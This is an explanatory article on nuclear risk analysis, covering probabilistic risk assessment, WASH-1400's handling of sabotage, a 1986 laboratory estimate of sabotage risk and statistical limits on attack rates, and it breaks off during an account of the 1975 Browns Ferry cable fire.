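# Random failure and intelligent adversaries in nuclear risk analysis

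## How nuclear engineers estimate accident risk and how they plan for attack

Nuclear risk analysis is the study of how a nuclear plant could harm the people around it, how likely that is, and how bad the harm would be. The central danger at a reactor is loss of cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so operators have to keep water moving through the core. If they can't, the fuel overheats and begins to release radioactive material. Cooling can fail by accident, such as when a pump breaks, a storm brings down power lines, or a technician leaves a valve shut, but someone could also wreck the pumps on purpose.

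Engineers analyse accidents and sabotage with different methods. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for breakdowns, mistakes and natural hazards, listing the sequences of events that could end in an accident and estimating the frequency and consequences of each. For sabotage, they assume an attack of a stated size and check that the defence would defeat it, without estimating how often such attacks occur. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees both.

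Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history written for the NRC, describes how reactor designers worked before they quantified accident risk. They listed "credible" events, such as a major break in the cooling system or the loss of power from the grid, and designed the plant to survive them. They considered a meteor strike possible but not credible, so they did not design for it. Engineers call the listed events design-basis accidents and the approach deterministic, although choosing which events to list involves a judgement about likelihood.

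General Electric, which ran the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for American weapons, made an early attempt to do better in 1953. Its statistics director at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, studying each link separately and combining the results. Within eight months the company realized that it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and, according to Bartel, neither the statisticians nor the reactor engineers knew enough about the other group's field. In the 1960s the nuclear industry adopted a better tool, the fault tree, from aerospace engineers.

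### What a PRA contains

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario then gets a likelihood and a measure of damage, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. They disliked the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, because it puts a rare catastrophe on a level with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products happen to match. (Analysts go on multiplying the two all the same.) The NRC now defines risk by the same three questions. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), the auditors used them to compare PRA with the deterministic approach. Under the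 deterministic approach, engineers take what can go wrong from a prescribed list, handle likelihood roughly or in words, and calculate the consequences rigorously. PRA lengthens the list and puts a calculated number on the likelihood.

An analyst begins with an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident sequence, such as a pipe break or the loss of outside power. The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safety system the plant needs, according to whether the system works or fails. Every path through the tree is an accident sequence. Some end with the reactor safely cooled and others with a damaged core.

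To estimate how likely a system is to fail, the analyst draws a second diagram, the fault tree, which works backward from the system's failure to its causes and joins them with "and" or "or". A pump with two power supplies stops only if supply one *and* supply two fail. A pipe with two valves in a row is blocked if one *or* the other sticks shut. The causes at the bottom of the tree are events for which engineers have data, or at least a defensible estimate, such as a motor failing to start or an operator missing a step.

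Analysts work through the trees to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. In an example from the NRC's glossary of risk terms, the grid fails, all the emergency diesel generators fail, and the electric cooling pumps break down. That combination causes an accident, but it is not minimal, because the pumps run on power from the generators and would have stopped anyway. The minimal cut set is the failure of the grid and all the generators.

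In the last step, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures that follow it, then add up all the sequences with the same outcome, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. For sequences that end in core damage, the sum is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. "Core damage" means that the fuel is in a bad enough state to threaten public health if the material it releases escaped. It does not require the fuel to melt or any material to leave the building. On the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page, an analysis that stops here is called a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material from the plant, and Level 3 to the resulting illness and land contamination, which depend on factors such as the wind and the success of an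 evacuation. The uncertainty grows at each level.

### A small example

A hypothetical plant loses outside power once in ten years on average, a frequency of 0.1 a year. It has two safety trains, A and B, each a complete set of equipment with its own generator and pump. Either train can cool the core alone, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. The event tree has three paths.

| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
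|---|---|---|
| Train A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Train A fails, train B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both trains fail and the core is damaged | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

So the core damage frequency is 0.00001 a year, provided the trains fail independently of each other.

A fault tree shows where the 1 in 100 comes from. Suppose the generator fails to start 6 times in 1,000, the pump fails 3 times in 1,000, and a technician leaves the train switched off after maintenance 1 time in 1,000. Any one of these disables the train, so its failure probability is about 0.01 (slightly less, because the sum counts double failures twice). Core damage requires one failure in each train, which gives nine minimal cut sets. The most frequent is the failure of both generators, at 36 in ten million a year. That is over a third of the total, so a manager with money for one improvement would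 probably look there. The least frequent, at 1 in ten million a year, is technicians leaving both trains switched off, and most engineers would not spend much time on it.

A core damage frequency of 0.00001 a year means that a single plant running for 40 years has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of core damage. This corresponds to an average of 100,000 years between accidents, but the average is not a forecast. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) warn in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the NRC, that such an average is a theoretical concept. In practice, an analyst can use it to calculate the probability of an event within a given period, and can combine it with other numbers.

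Real studies add up thousands or even millions of sequences. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactor units and found core damage frequencies from about 0.000004 to 0.0001 a year, with a median near 0.00005. The NRC Inspector General's auditors used the example of 100 reactors running for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years. Over that time, the expected number of accidents would be one at a core damage frequency of 0.001 a year and about 0.05 at the median Siu and colleagues found.

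Core damage accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency well by counting them. American light-water reactors, the standard commercial type, had one (Three Mile Island, in 1979) in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues estimate a rate of roughly 0.0003 per reactor-year, with a range from 0.00001 to 0.0008. Counting also ignores differences between plants and decades of modifications to each plant. It works much better for pumps and generators, which fail more often and are more alike. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) therefore breaks a rare accident down into events that happen fairly often. The result still depends on a model, and the median from the models is about six times lower than the rate from counting. Siu and colleagues attribute this gap to differences between plants and improvements over time, but they acknowledge that analysts should re-examine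 how they build their models when gaps are this large.

### What the multiplication assumes

The step from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.00001 looks like plain arithmetic, but it rests on claims about the world. In their appendix Siu and colleagues set out the standard ones. Initiating events arrive at random at a constant average rate λ, and an event in one year does not change the chance of an event in another. The probability of seeing exactly R events in T years is then

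P(R) = (λT)ᴿ e^(−λT) / R!

which is the Poisson distribution. A safety system, for its part, fails with the same probability p each time the plant calls on it, whatever it did the time before. Under these conditions the accident sequence also follows a Poisson distribution, with frequency λ × p, and that result is what entitles the analyst to multiply.

So the process has to be stable. Analysts assume that conditions hold steady enough around the time of the analysis. Nobody believes that the process is perfectly stable over decades, since plants change, sometimes in response to a PRA.

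The analyst also has to know how the failures depend on each other. Strictly, the second 0.01 in the example is the probability that train B fails *given that train A has already failed*. If some shared weakness raises that probability to 0.1, the core damage frequency rises tenfold, to 0.0001. When several components fail from one shared cause, as happened in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, engineers call it a common-cause failure. PRA can account for this kind of dependence as long as the analyst knows about it and uses the right conditional probability.

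Analyses of machinery usually also assume, without saying so, that failures do not respond to the defence. If the owner of the invented plant installs a third train, the grid does not start failing more often, and its failures are not timed to coincide with repairs to that train. The owner can therefore multiply the old numbers by another 0.01, dependence permitting, and claim the improvement. If the causes of failure did shift in response to each new safeguard, the analyst could not reuse last year's 0.1 or 0.01 in this year's calculation. Siu and colleagues state plainly that the equations no longer apply where the assumptions they list do not hold.

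### Chance, ignorance and degrees of belief

An outcome can be uncertain because of random variability, called "aleatory" uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, called "epistemic" uncertainty. Even if engineers knew that a pump fails on exactly 1 demand in 100, they could not tell whether it will start tomorrow. This uncertainty is aleatory, and more data will not remove it. But engineers do not know the exact failure rate either. If they have seen 2 failures in 200 tests, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower than 1 in 100. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more data reduces it. For example, 20 failures in 2,000 tests give the same ratio but a much more precise estimate. Siu and colleagues treat the boundary between the two kinds as a modelling choice, which the analyst ought to state openly.

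Kaplan and Garrick distinguish between frequency and probability. A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, and it is a measurable number even if the trials take place only in a thought experiment, such as running the same plant for millions of years. A *probability* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number. To give that number a fixed meaning, they used a lottery basket with 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is defined as your confidence that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. If you are just as confident that a certain horse will win tomorrow, your probability for the horse is also 0.632, even though the race will happen only once. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) likewise use relative frequency for variability and subjective probability for lack of knowledge.

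A PRA uses both frequency and degree of belief. Nobody knows the exact core damage frequency, so the analyst spreads belief over its possible values. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant where the analyst is 90 percent sure that the core damage frequency lies between 0.000001 and 0.0001 a year. On the usual curve the median is 0.00001, but the high values pull the mean up to 0.000027. NRC guidance compares the mean with its numerical limits, so if two plants have the same median, the one engineers know less about can look worse. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page, modern PRAs add a fourth question to the original three, which is how confident analysts are in the answers.

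An old complaint about PRA is that the list of scenarios can never be complete, and that the dangerous scenario is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding a category called "other" to the list. Analysts have some evidence about this category, because nothing in it has happened so far in all the years of reactor operation, and they can use Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) to work out how far that should lower their estimate. This is a reasonable answer for machinery, but it works less well the more the world changes, because a record without such events is good evidence about the future only while the conditions that produced it persist.

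Their definition also allows probabilities that cannot be found by counting events. Analysts can state a probability that terrorists will attack a given plant next year, just as they can for the horse. That probability would describe the analysts' state of knowledge, but it could still change over time or with the number of guards at the gate.

### Planning for an attack

Security planners start from an adversary, an agent who chooses actions to cause harm and can adapt them to the defence. They do not estimate how often one will appear. They work from the design basis threat, the official description of the adversary that a facility must be able to defeat, including the attackers' weapons, vehicles and any inside help. The plant's owner must be ready for any attack within that description but need not plan to defeat a stronger force alone. As with the old design-basis accident, the challenge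 is prescribed, its frequency is not calculated, and the result must pass a strict test. The approach is also a form of bounding, which means designing for an assumed worst case within a stated limit. According to the NRC's glossary, risk analysts doing a bounding calculation for human error set the probability of the error to 1, and security planners in effect do the same for the attack.

Planners identify target sets, which are combinations of equipment or actions whose loss together would lead to the harm that the defence must prevent. The defence succeeds if the guards stop the attackers before they complete any one set, and exercises with mock attackers test whether the guards can do this. A plant that passes has shown that it could probably beat an opponent of the stated strength on the day of the exercise, against the tactics the mock attackers chose. The plant still has no estimate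 of how much risk remains, so it has no direct way to decide whether to spend the next million dollars on a guard tower or a spare generator.

PRA exists to make that sort of comparison, and part of it carries over to sabotage. The core loses its cooling whether a bearing seizes or somebody cuts the cable, so a list of minimal cut sets is a good start on a list of target sets. The numbers are harder to carry over. In the invented plant, engineers would have to replace the 0.1 with the yearly rate of attempted attacks. The two factors of 0.01 are for trains that break down by accident, whereas an attacker who knew the plant would target both. The lowest-ranked cut set, in which both trains are switched off, has a frequency of one in ten million a year, but a malicious employee might bring it about in a few minutes with two switches. Since the first full-scale PRA of a nuclear plant in 1975,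 regulators, courts and engineers have given different answers to whether PRA can be extended to such an opponent or whether attack needs a different method altogether.

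## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the omission of sabotage

In August 1972 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that then regulated American reactors, told Congress that his staff had begun a study of reactor accidents. Congress would have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and the AEC wanted a better basis for its advice. Its major earlier study, by Brookhaven National Laboratory, dated from 1957, before any commercial plant was running. That study had worked out an upper limit on the harm a large accident could do but paid little attention to how likely such an accident was.

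Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the new study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. It took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, so the NRC published the final version that October as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

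In its instructions to Rasmussen, the AEC conceded that the state of knowledge probably would not allow a complete analysis of very unlikely accidents, and asked him to set out the uncertainty wherever it was large. It had reason to be cautious, because engineers using these reliability methods had generally arrived at failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience.

### What the team calculated

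Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail, one of each common American design. They chose the largest plant of each type that was about to start operating, because they needed final drawings and maintenance procedures to build their fault trees. They then applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (0.00005 a year, compared with 0.00006 in the August 1974 draft). For 100 reactors, that means a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt somewhere in the country each year. The study expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant and to cause less than a million dollars of damage there. It used a computer to model about 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. The worst would kill 3,300 people soon after the accident,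 with a probability of about one in a billion per plant per year. The study judged that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

The team also considered outside causes such as earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. Critics of the draft said it had the frequency of earthquakes wrong. The team consulted newer research on ground motion in the eastern United States and found that an earthquake at the usual design limit was 20 to 50 times more likely than the draft had assumed. They also found new evidence that safety systems would survive one better than they had thought. They changed both figures and still concluded that earthquakes added little to the total risk. One can doubt that conclusion, but the case is a useful comparison for sabotage because the critics and the team were arguing about measurements, and better measurements changed the calculation.

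In the executive summary, the team wrote that nobody could prove the study had included all accidents, but that their systematic search made it unlikely they had missed any large enough to change the overall risk. They said they had covered equipment failures, operator errors, maintenance errors and natural forces, but they did not mention sabotage anywhere in the summary's 12 pages.

### The one-page reply on sabotage

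The main report does discuss sabotage, in its sections on the study's limitations, other external causes and developments in method. The reply to critics is in an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975). About 90 organizations and individuals sent in some 1,800 pages of comments, and eight of these commenters raised sabotage. The eight included a study group of the American Physical Society, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the research institute Resources for the Future, and the energy analyst Amory Lovins. They wanted the team to evaluate how vulnerable nuclear plants were to sabotage and what consequences it could have.

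In the draft, the team had concluded that nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage, but that its consequences would be no greater than the largest they had calculated from other causes. They kept this position after looking into the matter further, and added that nuclear plants have built-in features that make sabotage difficult and appear far less susceptible to it than most other civil or industrial targets. They expected successful sabotage to do only a small fraction of the worst harm calculated in the study. They had also passed on recommendations for better security, some of which were already in force.

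The Reactor Safety Study did not estimate the probability of sabotage because no comprehensive method existed for doing so for *any* target, a problem that more work on reactors would not have solved. It sensibly concluded that the level of protection mattered a great deal. But it also said that, with then-current security measures, the probability of successful sabotage appeared to be low and would probably fall further.

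Part of this is easy to defend, because an engineer can judge that a fence makes an attack harder without knowing how many attackers there are. The word "low" is harder to defend, because the reader needs to know what it is low compared with. For sabotage to make no real difference to a total of 0.00005 a year, its contribution has to be well below that figure. The team offered no argument that it was, and by their own account they had no method for making one.

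The claim about consequences is stronger, though the reply gives no calculation to support it. The reasoning is probably that a core holds a fixed amount of radioactive material, and the worst accidents in the study already combined a melted core with failed containment, bad weather and a large population downwind. A saboteur would have trouble causing a worse accident at the same reactor, so the claim seems reasonable as a statement about the maximum consequences.

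Even if sabotage could do no more harm than the worst accident, it could still add substantially to the risk. In the team's figures, the worst accident happens in only about one core melt in 50,000 (one in a billion divided by one in 20,000), because so many independent failures have to coincide. A saboteur who understood the plant could attack the cooling and containment systems on the same night, and choose a night when the wind was blowing towards a city. The chance of harm near the maximum could therefore be much higher than in an accidental core melt. The team expected successful sabotage to do much less harm than the maximum, but this relied on an assumption about the saboteurs' skill and aims, which may well be true of most of them.

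There is also a fair argument for leaving sabotage out. The study's purpose was to compare reactor accidents with other accidents, such as fires, dam failures and plane crashes. People can attack dams and aircraft too, and the team did not count those attacks either. Leaving sabotage off both sides is consistent if the comparison covers only accidents. But the result is then not the total risk of living near a reactor, and the NRC encouraged people to read it that way. The NRC announced in its press release that a person near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and its chairman called the study a meaningful estimate of the public risks of operating reactors.

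### The exclusion after 1975

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the commission set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978, and the commission responded with a policy statement in January 1979. Stephen Lewis, a lawyer for the NRC staff, sent that statement and a survey of how the staff had been using the study to a licensing appeal board in a letter (Lewis 1979).

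The review group considered event trees and fault trees the best tool available for estimating accident probabilities, given enough data. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the team had greatly understated their uncertainty. It cited thin data, some questionable statistics, and an inability to quantify failures that share a cause. It also found that the team had evaded or ignored some of its critics' better comments. The commission did not identify those comments in its statement, so it is unclear whether they included any of the eight on sabotage.

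The commission accepted all of this. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. In their survey, the staff had found only three licensing matters that needed re-examining as a result, which suggests that the overall estimate had mattered more in public debate than in licensing. The commission still wanted its staff to use probabilistic methods more, wherever the data and techniques were good enough.

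The policy statement does not mention sabotage, either as a failing of the study or as something to correct. Its condition about adequate data was still relevant to sabotage, because an analyst who followed it would estimate the failure rate of a diesel generator but not the probability of an attack by saboteurs.

In August 1986 the commission adopted safety goals that set out how much risk a nuclear plant may add for its neighbours. Under one goal, reactor accidents should add no more than a tenth of one percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents. The commission left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because, it said, it had no basis for measuring those risks, but it intended to keep them at their present, very low level. Rasmussen's team had written something similar eleven years earlier, and the commission's position has the same weakness, because it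 called the risks very low while declining to measure them.

Later standards also left sabotage out of their scope. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish the standard that American analysts follow for PRAs. It covers internal failures and external hazards of every kind, but not accidents caused on purpose.

### A laboratory that did estimate it

In January 1986, *A Ranking of Sabotage/Tampering Avoidance Technology Alternatives* gave a frequency for core melt from sabotage. Andrews, Tabatabai and colleagues had done the work at Pacific Northwest Laboratory in Washington State under contract to the NRC, which adopted its safety goals seven months later. They described it as the first attempt to calculate a core melt frequency from historical records of sabotage and tampering.

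The NRC asked because it had been considering since 1978 whether to require reactor designs that were harder to sabotage. It had a list of 25 possible changes. Some were expensive, such as a third complete set of safety equipment, and others were cheap, such as television cameras in sensitive rooms or a rule that nobody works in those rooms alone. The NRC wanted to know which changes were worth further study, and the design basis threat was no help because it contains no frequencies.

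The team first divided deliberate damage into two kinds, to fit the structure of a PRA. *Sabotage* meant a deliberate act that starts an accident sequence, such as forcing the reactor to shut down suddenly. *Tampering* meant damage that disables safety equipment without starting an accident sequence, so it matters only if an ordinary accident begins before somebody finds and repairs the damage. A saboteur who also disables safety equipment commits both sabotage and tampering.

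They used two sets of records. The NRC's list of security events from 1976 to 1983 had 833 entries, more than half of them bomb threats. It included 47 acts of vandalism, 37 of which had damaged plant systems, but no damage by an outside intruder. It also included no sabotage as the NRC defined it, which was a deliberate act that could endanger the public through radiation. The Department of Energy had records of more than 4,000 offences at its facilities over 35 years, most of them petty theft and similar misconduct. The team used only the serious offences that involved nuclear materials or equipment.

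One of these was the 1961 explosion of SL-1, a small test reactor in Idaho, which killed its three operators. Some people suspected that one of the operators had caused it deliberately, but nobody ever proved it. The team counted the explosion as the only case of sabotage combined with tampering.

They then weighted each type of event by its relevance to a working power plant. They gave vandalism a lower weight because much of it had happened at plants still under construction, where access is easier. They gave a weight of 0.5 to each of two incidents in which somebody had shut down a reactor, apparently to embarrass the management. They gave SL-1 a weight of 0.1 because it was so different from a commercial plant. The weighted total was equivalent to 47 damaging events. Vandalism made up 73 percent of them, arson 13 percent, and sabotage combined with tampering about 0.2 percent.

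American power reactors had by then run for 575 reactor-years, so the 47 damaging events amounted to about one every 12 years at each plant. The team assumed that the damage from each event would go unrepaired for a month, so a plant would be in a damaged state about 0.7 percent of the time. An accident sequence that starts with a loss of outside power once in ten years would therefore coincide with damage from tampering about 0.0007 times a year. For those occasions, the team raised the failure probabilities in the PRA, assuming that a vandal always breaks the intended piece of equipment and has a 10 percent chance of breaking each of the others nearby.

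The team still had to decide which equipment the vandal would attack. They used classified studies of two plants, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Arkansas Nuclear One, which listed the combinations of rooms where damage could lead to a release. These combinations are similar to target sets, but defined by location. The team assumed the attacker knew the plant well, picked a pair of rooms at each plant, and reran the PRA with the equipment in those rooms damaged.

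| Deliberate act | Grand Gulf | Arkansas Nuclear One |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering, main target in an ordinary protected area | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |
| Tampering, main target in an area with tighter access | 0.0000009 | 0.00003 |
| Sabotage alone | 0.0000001 | 0.0000003 |
| Sabotage with tampering | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The figures are core melts per reactor-year. The largest, in the bottom row, is four times the core melt frequency that Rasmussen's team had calculated for all accidents together. It is the same for both plants, although their designs are quite different, because it comes from a weight of 0.1 for SL-1 divided by 575 reactor-years, and not from the PRA. The result, 0.00017, was rounded up, apparently with the assumption that the core melts every time.

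### How the ranking worked

To rank the 25 changes, the staff scored each one by judgement. They gave up to 12 points for removing places from which one person could both start an accident and disable the safety systems, up to 6 for discouraging or obstructing saboteurs, and fewer for other benefits. They then converted the total into a percentage reduction, on a scale that gave disproportionately more weight to high scores. Two extra cooling pumps in a protected bunker scored 24 points, which counted as a 50 percent reduction, or 0.0001 core melts a year. The rule against working alone scored 9 points, which counted as 5 percent, and the cameras scored 4, which counted as 1 percent.

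The team rated seven changes as high priority, nine as medium, and eight as low or not worth pursuing, and left one out for lack of information. The bunkered pumps ranked first by a wide margin, followed by the third set of safety equipment. The changes that ranked well generally protected large parts of the plant or made it less dependent on the control room. The team also checked how each change would affect ordinary accidents. They moved the proposal for emergency power to non-safety equipment down the list because it would have made accidents slightly more likely.

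The team analyzed the third set of safety equipment differently for accidents and for sabotage. To calculate its effect on accidents at Arkansas, they gave the new equipment the same failure probability as the old and multiplied the two, which reduced the figure for one part of the emergency cooling system from 0.014 to 0.0002. For sabotage, they pointed out that a third set in the same place as the others would not help much, because the attackers would only need more time or a larger group. They therefore assumed that the owner would put it in a separate, protected building, which there would have been less reason to pay for if random failure were the only concern.

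Andrews and colleagues used the historical data only to put sabotage on roughly the same scale as a PRA, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a measure of the actual risk to the public. They did not do a rigorous uncertainty analysis, and they thought the figure for sabotage with tampering was highly uncertain and might be too high for power reactors. Another reason to suspect that it is too high is that they counted SL-1, a government test reactor, but divided by the operating years of commercial plants alone.

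The team defended its ranking by arguing that different assumptions could greatly change the size of the reductions but would have little effect on their order. Its own tables suggest that the order at the top of the list depends heavily on what the team believed about the 1961 SL-1 explosion. If SL-1 was an accident, its weight should be zero, and only the tampering figures separate the main proposals. On those figures, the bunkered pumps prevent 0.000001 core melts a year, fewer than the third set of safety equipment (0.00001) or the rule against working alone (0.000002). Another high-priority change, which would have used the control-rod system to supply cooling water, has no effect on tampering.

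This makes the study a weak counterexample to the claim that nobody could estimate the risk of sabotage. The team showed that an analyst can produce a number, and that producing it is useful because it made them go through the plant room by room and ask what each change would do against somebody who knew where to go. But the commission said it left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and the team, which had just tried to measure it, did not claim to have found one.

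### Estimating an attack rate when there have been no attacks

A simpler way to estimate how often attacks damage a reactor's core is to look at the record of attacks and ignore the plant's design. Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and no attack is publicly known to have damaged the core of one.

If successful attacks arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing none in T reactor-years as

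P(0) = e^(−λT)

The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have been only 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = 3.0, so λ is 3.0 / 20,000, or 0.00015 a year.

A best estimate takes one more step, because zero divided by 20,000 is zero, and hardly anyone believes that successful attacks are impossible. Bayesian analysts start from a prior, a spread of belief over the possible rates before they look at the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for somebody who wants to assume very little. For a Poisson rate it is proportional to 1/√λ. Multiplying it by the probability of the clean record gives

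p(λ) ∝ λ^(−1/2) e^(−λT)

which is a gamma distribution with a mean of 1/(2T). In effect, the analyst proceeds as if half an attack had occurred. With 20,000 reactor-years the mean is 0.000025 a year, or one successful attack in 40,000 reactor-years.

An analyst who uses the Jeffreys prior should be 95 percent sure that the rate is below about 0.0001, which is lower than the bound of 0.00015. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, doubles the mean to 0.00005 and brings the 95 percent limit back to 0.00015. When there are no events to count, much of the estimate comes from the prior.

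The same arithmetic shows how little the record could have told earlier analysts.

| Clean record | Reactor-years | Jeffreys mean, per year | 95% upper bound, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial plants when Rasmussen's team reported | 200 | 0.0025 | 0.015 |
| US commercial plants in 1983 | 575 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |
| Commercial plants worldwide today | 20,000 | 0.000025 | 0.00015 |

In 1975 the operating record of 200 reactor-years was compatible with a successful attack every 70 reactor-years. It was also compatible with an accidental core melt that often, since no commercial plant of the kind in the study had melted its fuel in that time. Rasmussen's team used fault trees and data on pumps and valves to reach a much lower rate for accidents, one core melt every 20,000 reactor-years, but they had no equivalent methods or data for sabotage.

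The longer record of 20,000 reactor-years without a successful attack does rule out some attack rates. A steady rate of one successful attack per 1,000 reactor-years would have produced about 20 by now. Even the Pacific Northwest figure of 0.00017 a year looks too high as a worldwide average, because the chance of such a record at that rate is about 3 percent.

But the record does not show whether the risk of sabotage was small enough to leave out. The Jeffreys mean for sabotage is half the 0.00005 that Rasmussen's team calculated for accidents, and the upper bound is three times the accident figure. Even after fifty more years of operation, a count of zero is consistent with sabotage being either a minor addition to the risk of core damage or the larger part of it.

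The figure of 0.000025 should also not be read as a forecast. The rate of successful attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the record establishes neither. If there is one serious attempt in every 1,000 reactor-years and the guards defeat 39 out of 40, the rate of successful attacks is 0.000025 per reactor-year. The rate is the same if there is one attempt in every 40,000 reactor-years and the guards never stop anybody. Removing the guards would raise the rate fortyfold in the first case and change nothing in the second. A plant owner looking only at the clean record can't tell which case applies, and could easily take the guards' success as proof that they are unnecessary.

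The calculation also assumes a constant rate and independent events. The 20,000 reactor-years come from many countries over about seventy years, during which plant security and the potential attackers changed greatly. Attacks may not be independent, because an army or terrorist organization that decides to attack reactors may attack several in the same month. So 400 reactors operating for a year without an attack do not provide 400 independent pieces of evidence that no such decision is coming. Attackers may also react to the analysis itself if they learn which plants the defenders consider safe.

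Rasmussen's team advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to extend their results beyond the first 100 plants, which they expected to be running within five years, and suggested repeating the study after about five years. They set these limits even though pumps and valves change slowly. An estimate of how often people will attack needs limits at least as strict, because a war or a new political movement can make it obsolete in weeks.

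The Pacific Northwest team tried to make up for the small number of attacks by counting vandalism and arson, much as a PRA relies on the failures of single pumps and generators. Routine tests of a generator are evidence about how it will perform in an emergency, because the same machine has to start when the grid goes down. The vandals in the NRC's files were mostly employees with a grievance, and the team found no sign that they had wanted to harm anyone outside the plant. The frequency of their wire-cutting is therefore only weak evidence about how often somebody will try to melt the core.

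## The Browns Ferry fire and failures that strike several systems at once

On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was revising its draft, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to cables with a candle. They were resealing a hole they had opened in the wall between the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building to run extra cables through it. The plant keeps the air pressure slightly higher on the cable-room side, so a bad seal lets air through. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a bulletin from that April, the workers were checking a temporary seal by watching whether the candle flame moved. The polyurethane seal caught fire.

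Power and control cables for much of the plant ran through the cable spreading room, directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. The fire spread along the cables into the reactor building, where it burned about 20 feet above the floor and was hard to reach. Portable carbon dioxide extinguishers did not put it out. At about seven in the evening the fire department got permission to use water, and the fire was out by 7:45, about seven and a half hours after it began. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the fire damaged about 1,600 cables, of which 628 served safety equipment.

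American plants usually have two redundant sets of safety equipment, Division I and Division II, so that one can fail without endangering the core. The fire damaged cables in both. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and Unit 2 lost many of its, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013).

### How the operators kept the core cool

Unit 1 was in the worse position. The reactor had shut down, but its fuel was still producing heat. Shortly after one o'clock a valve on the main steam line closed. According to event notes published by the NRC, steam could then no longer reach the condenser, so it stayed in the reactor and kept the pressure up, and the main feedwater pumps, which ran on that steam, stopped.

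One small pump was still pushing water into the reactor at high pressure. It normally supplied the mechanism that moves the control rods, and it could not keep the core covered by itself. The operators could still work four of the reactor's 11 relief valves from the control room. They opened these to let steam out, which lowered the pressure enough for an ordinary condensate pump to add water as well. Neither pump was part of the emergency cooling system.

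About five and a half hours into the fire, the controls for those relief valves failed too. The fuel was giving off less heat by then, so the crew had more time to fix them than it would have had at one o'clock. Repairs took 3 hours and 50 minutes. The crew restored normal shutdown cooling at 4:30 the next morning, and the core was undamaged.

### The fire in the final Reactor Safety Study

In their 1974 draft, Rasmussen's team considered large electrical fires but did not calculate their risk. They judged that a fire near the cable spreading room was fairly unlikely to start, that firefighting would limit it, and that even if it spread, features such as the separation between cables made a large release unlikely. There was no release at Browns Ferry, though cable separation was not the reason. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the fire in its comments on the draft as a reason to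 look harder at failures with a shared cause. The team responded with a calculation, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed with its replies to the other comments.

The team started from the fire as it had happened and asked how likely the core had been to melt. They focused on the period when the crew would have had about two hours to restore cooling if the last relief valves had failed. They identified four ways to prevent a melt and estimated the chance that each would fail.

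| What could have saved the core | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| A relief valve that kept working, or that the crew repaired in time | 0.06 |
| Running a backup cooling pump on steam from another boiler | 0.4 |
| Opening a bypass to roughly double the flow from the control-rod pump | 0.3 |
| Restoring power to the standby liquid control pumps | 0.4 |

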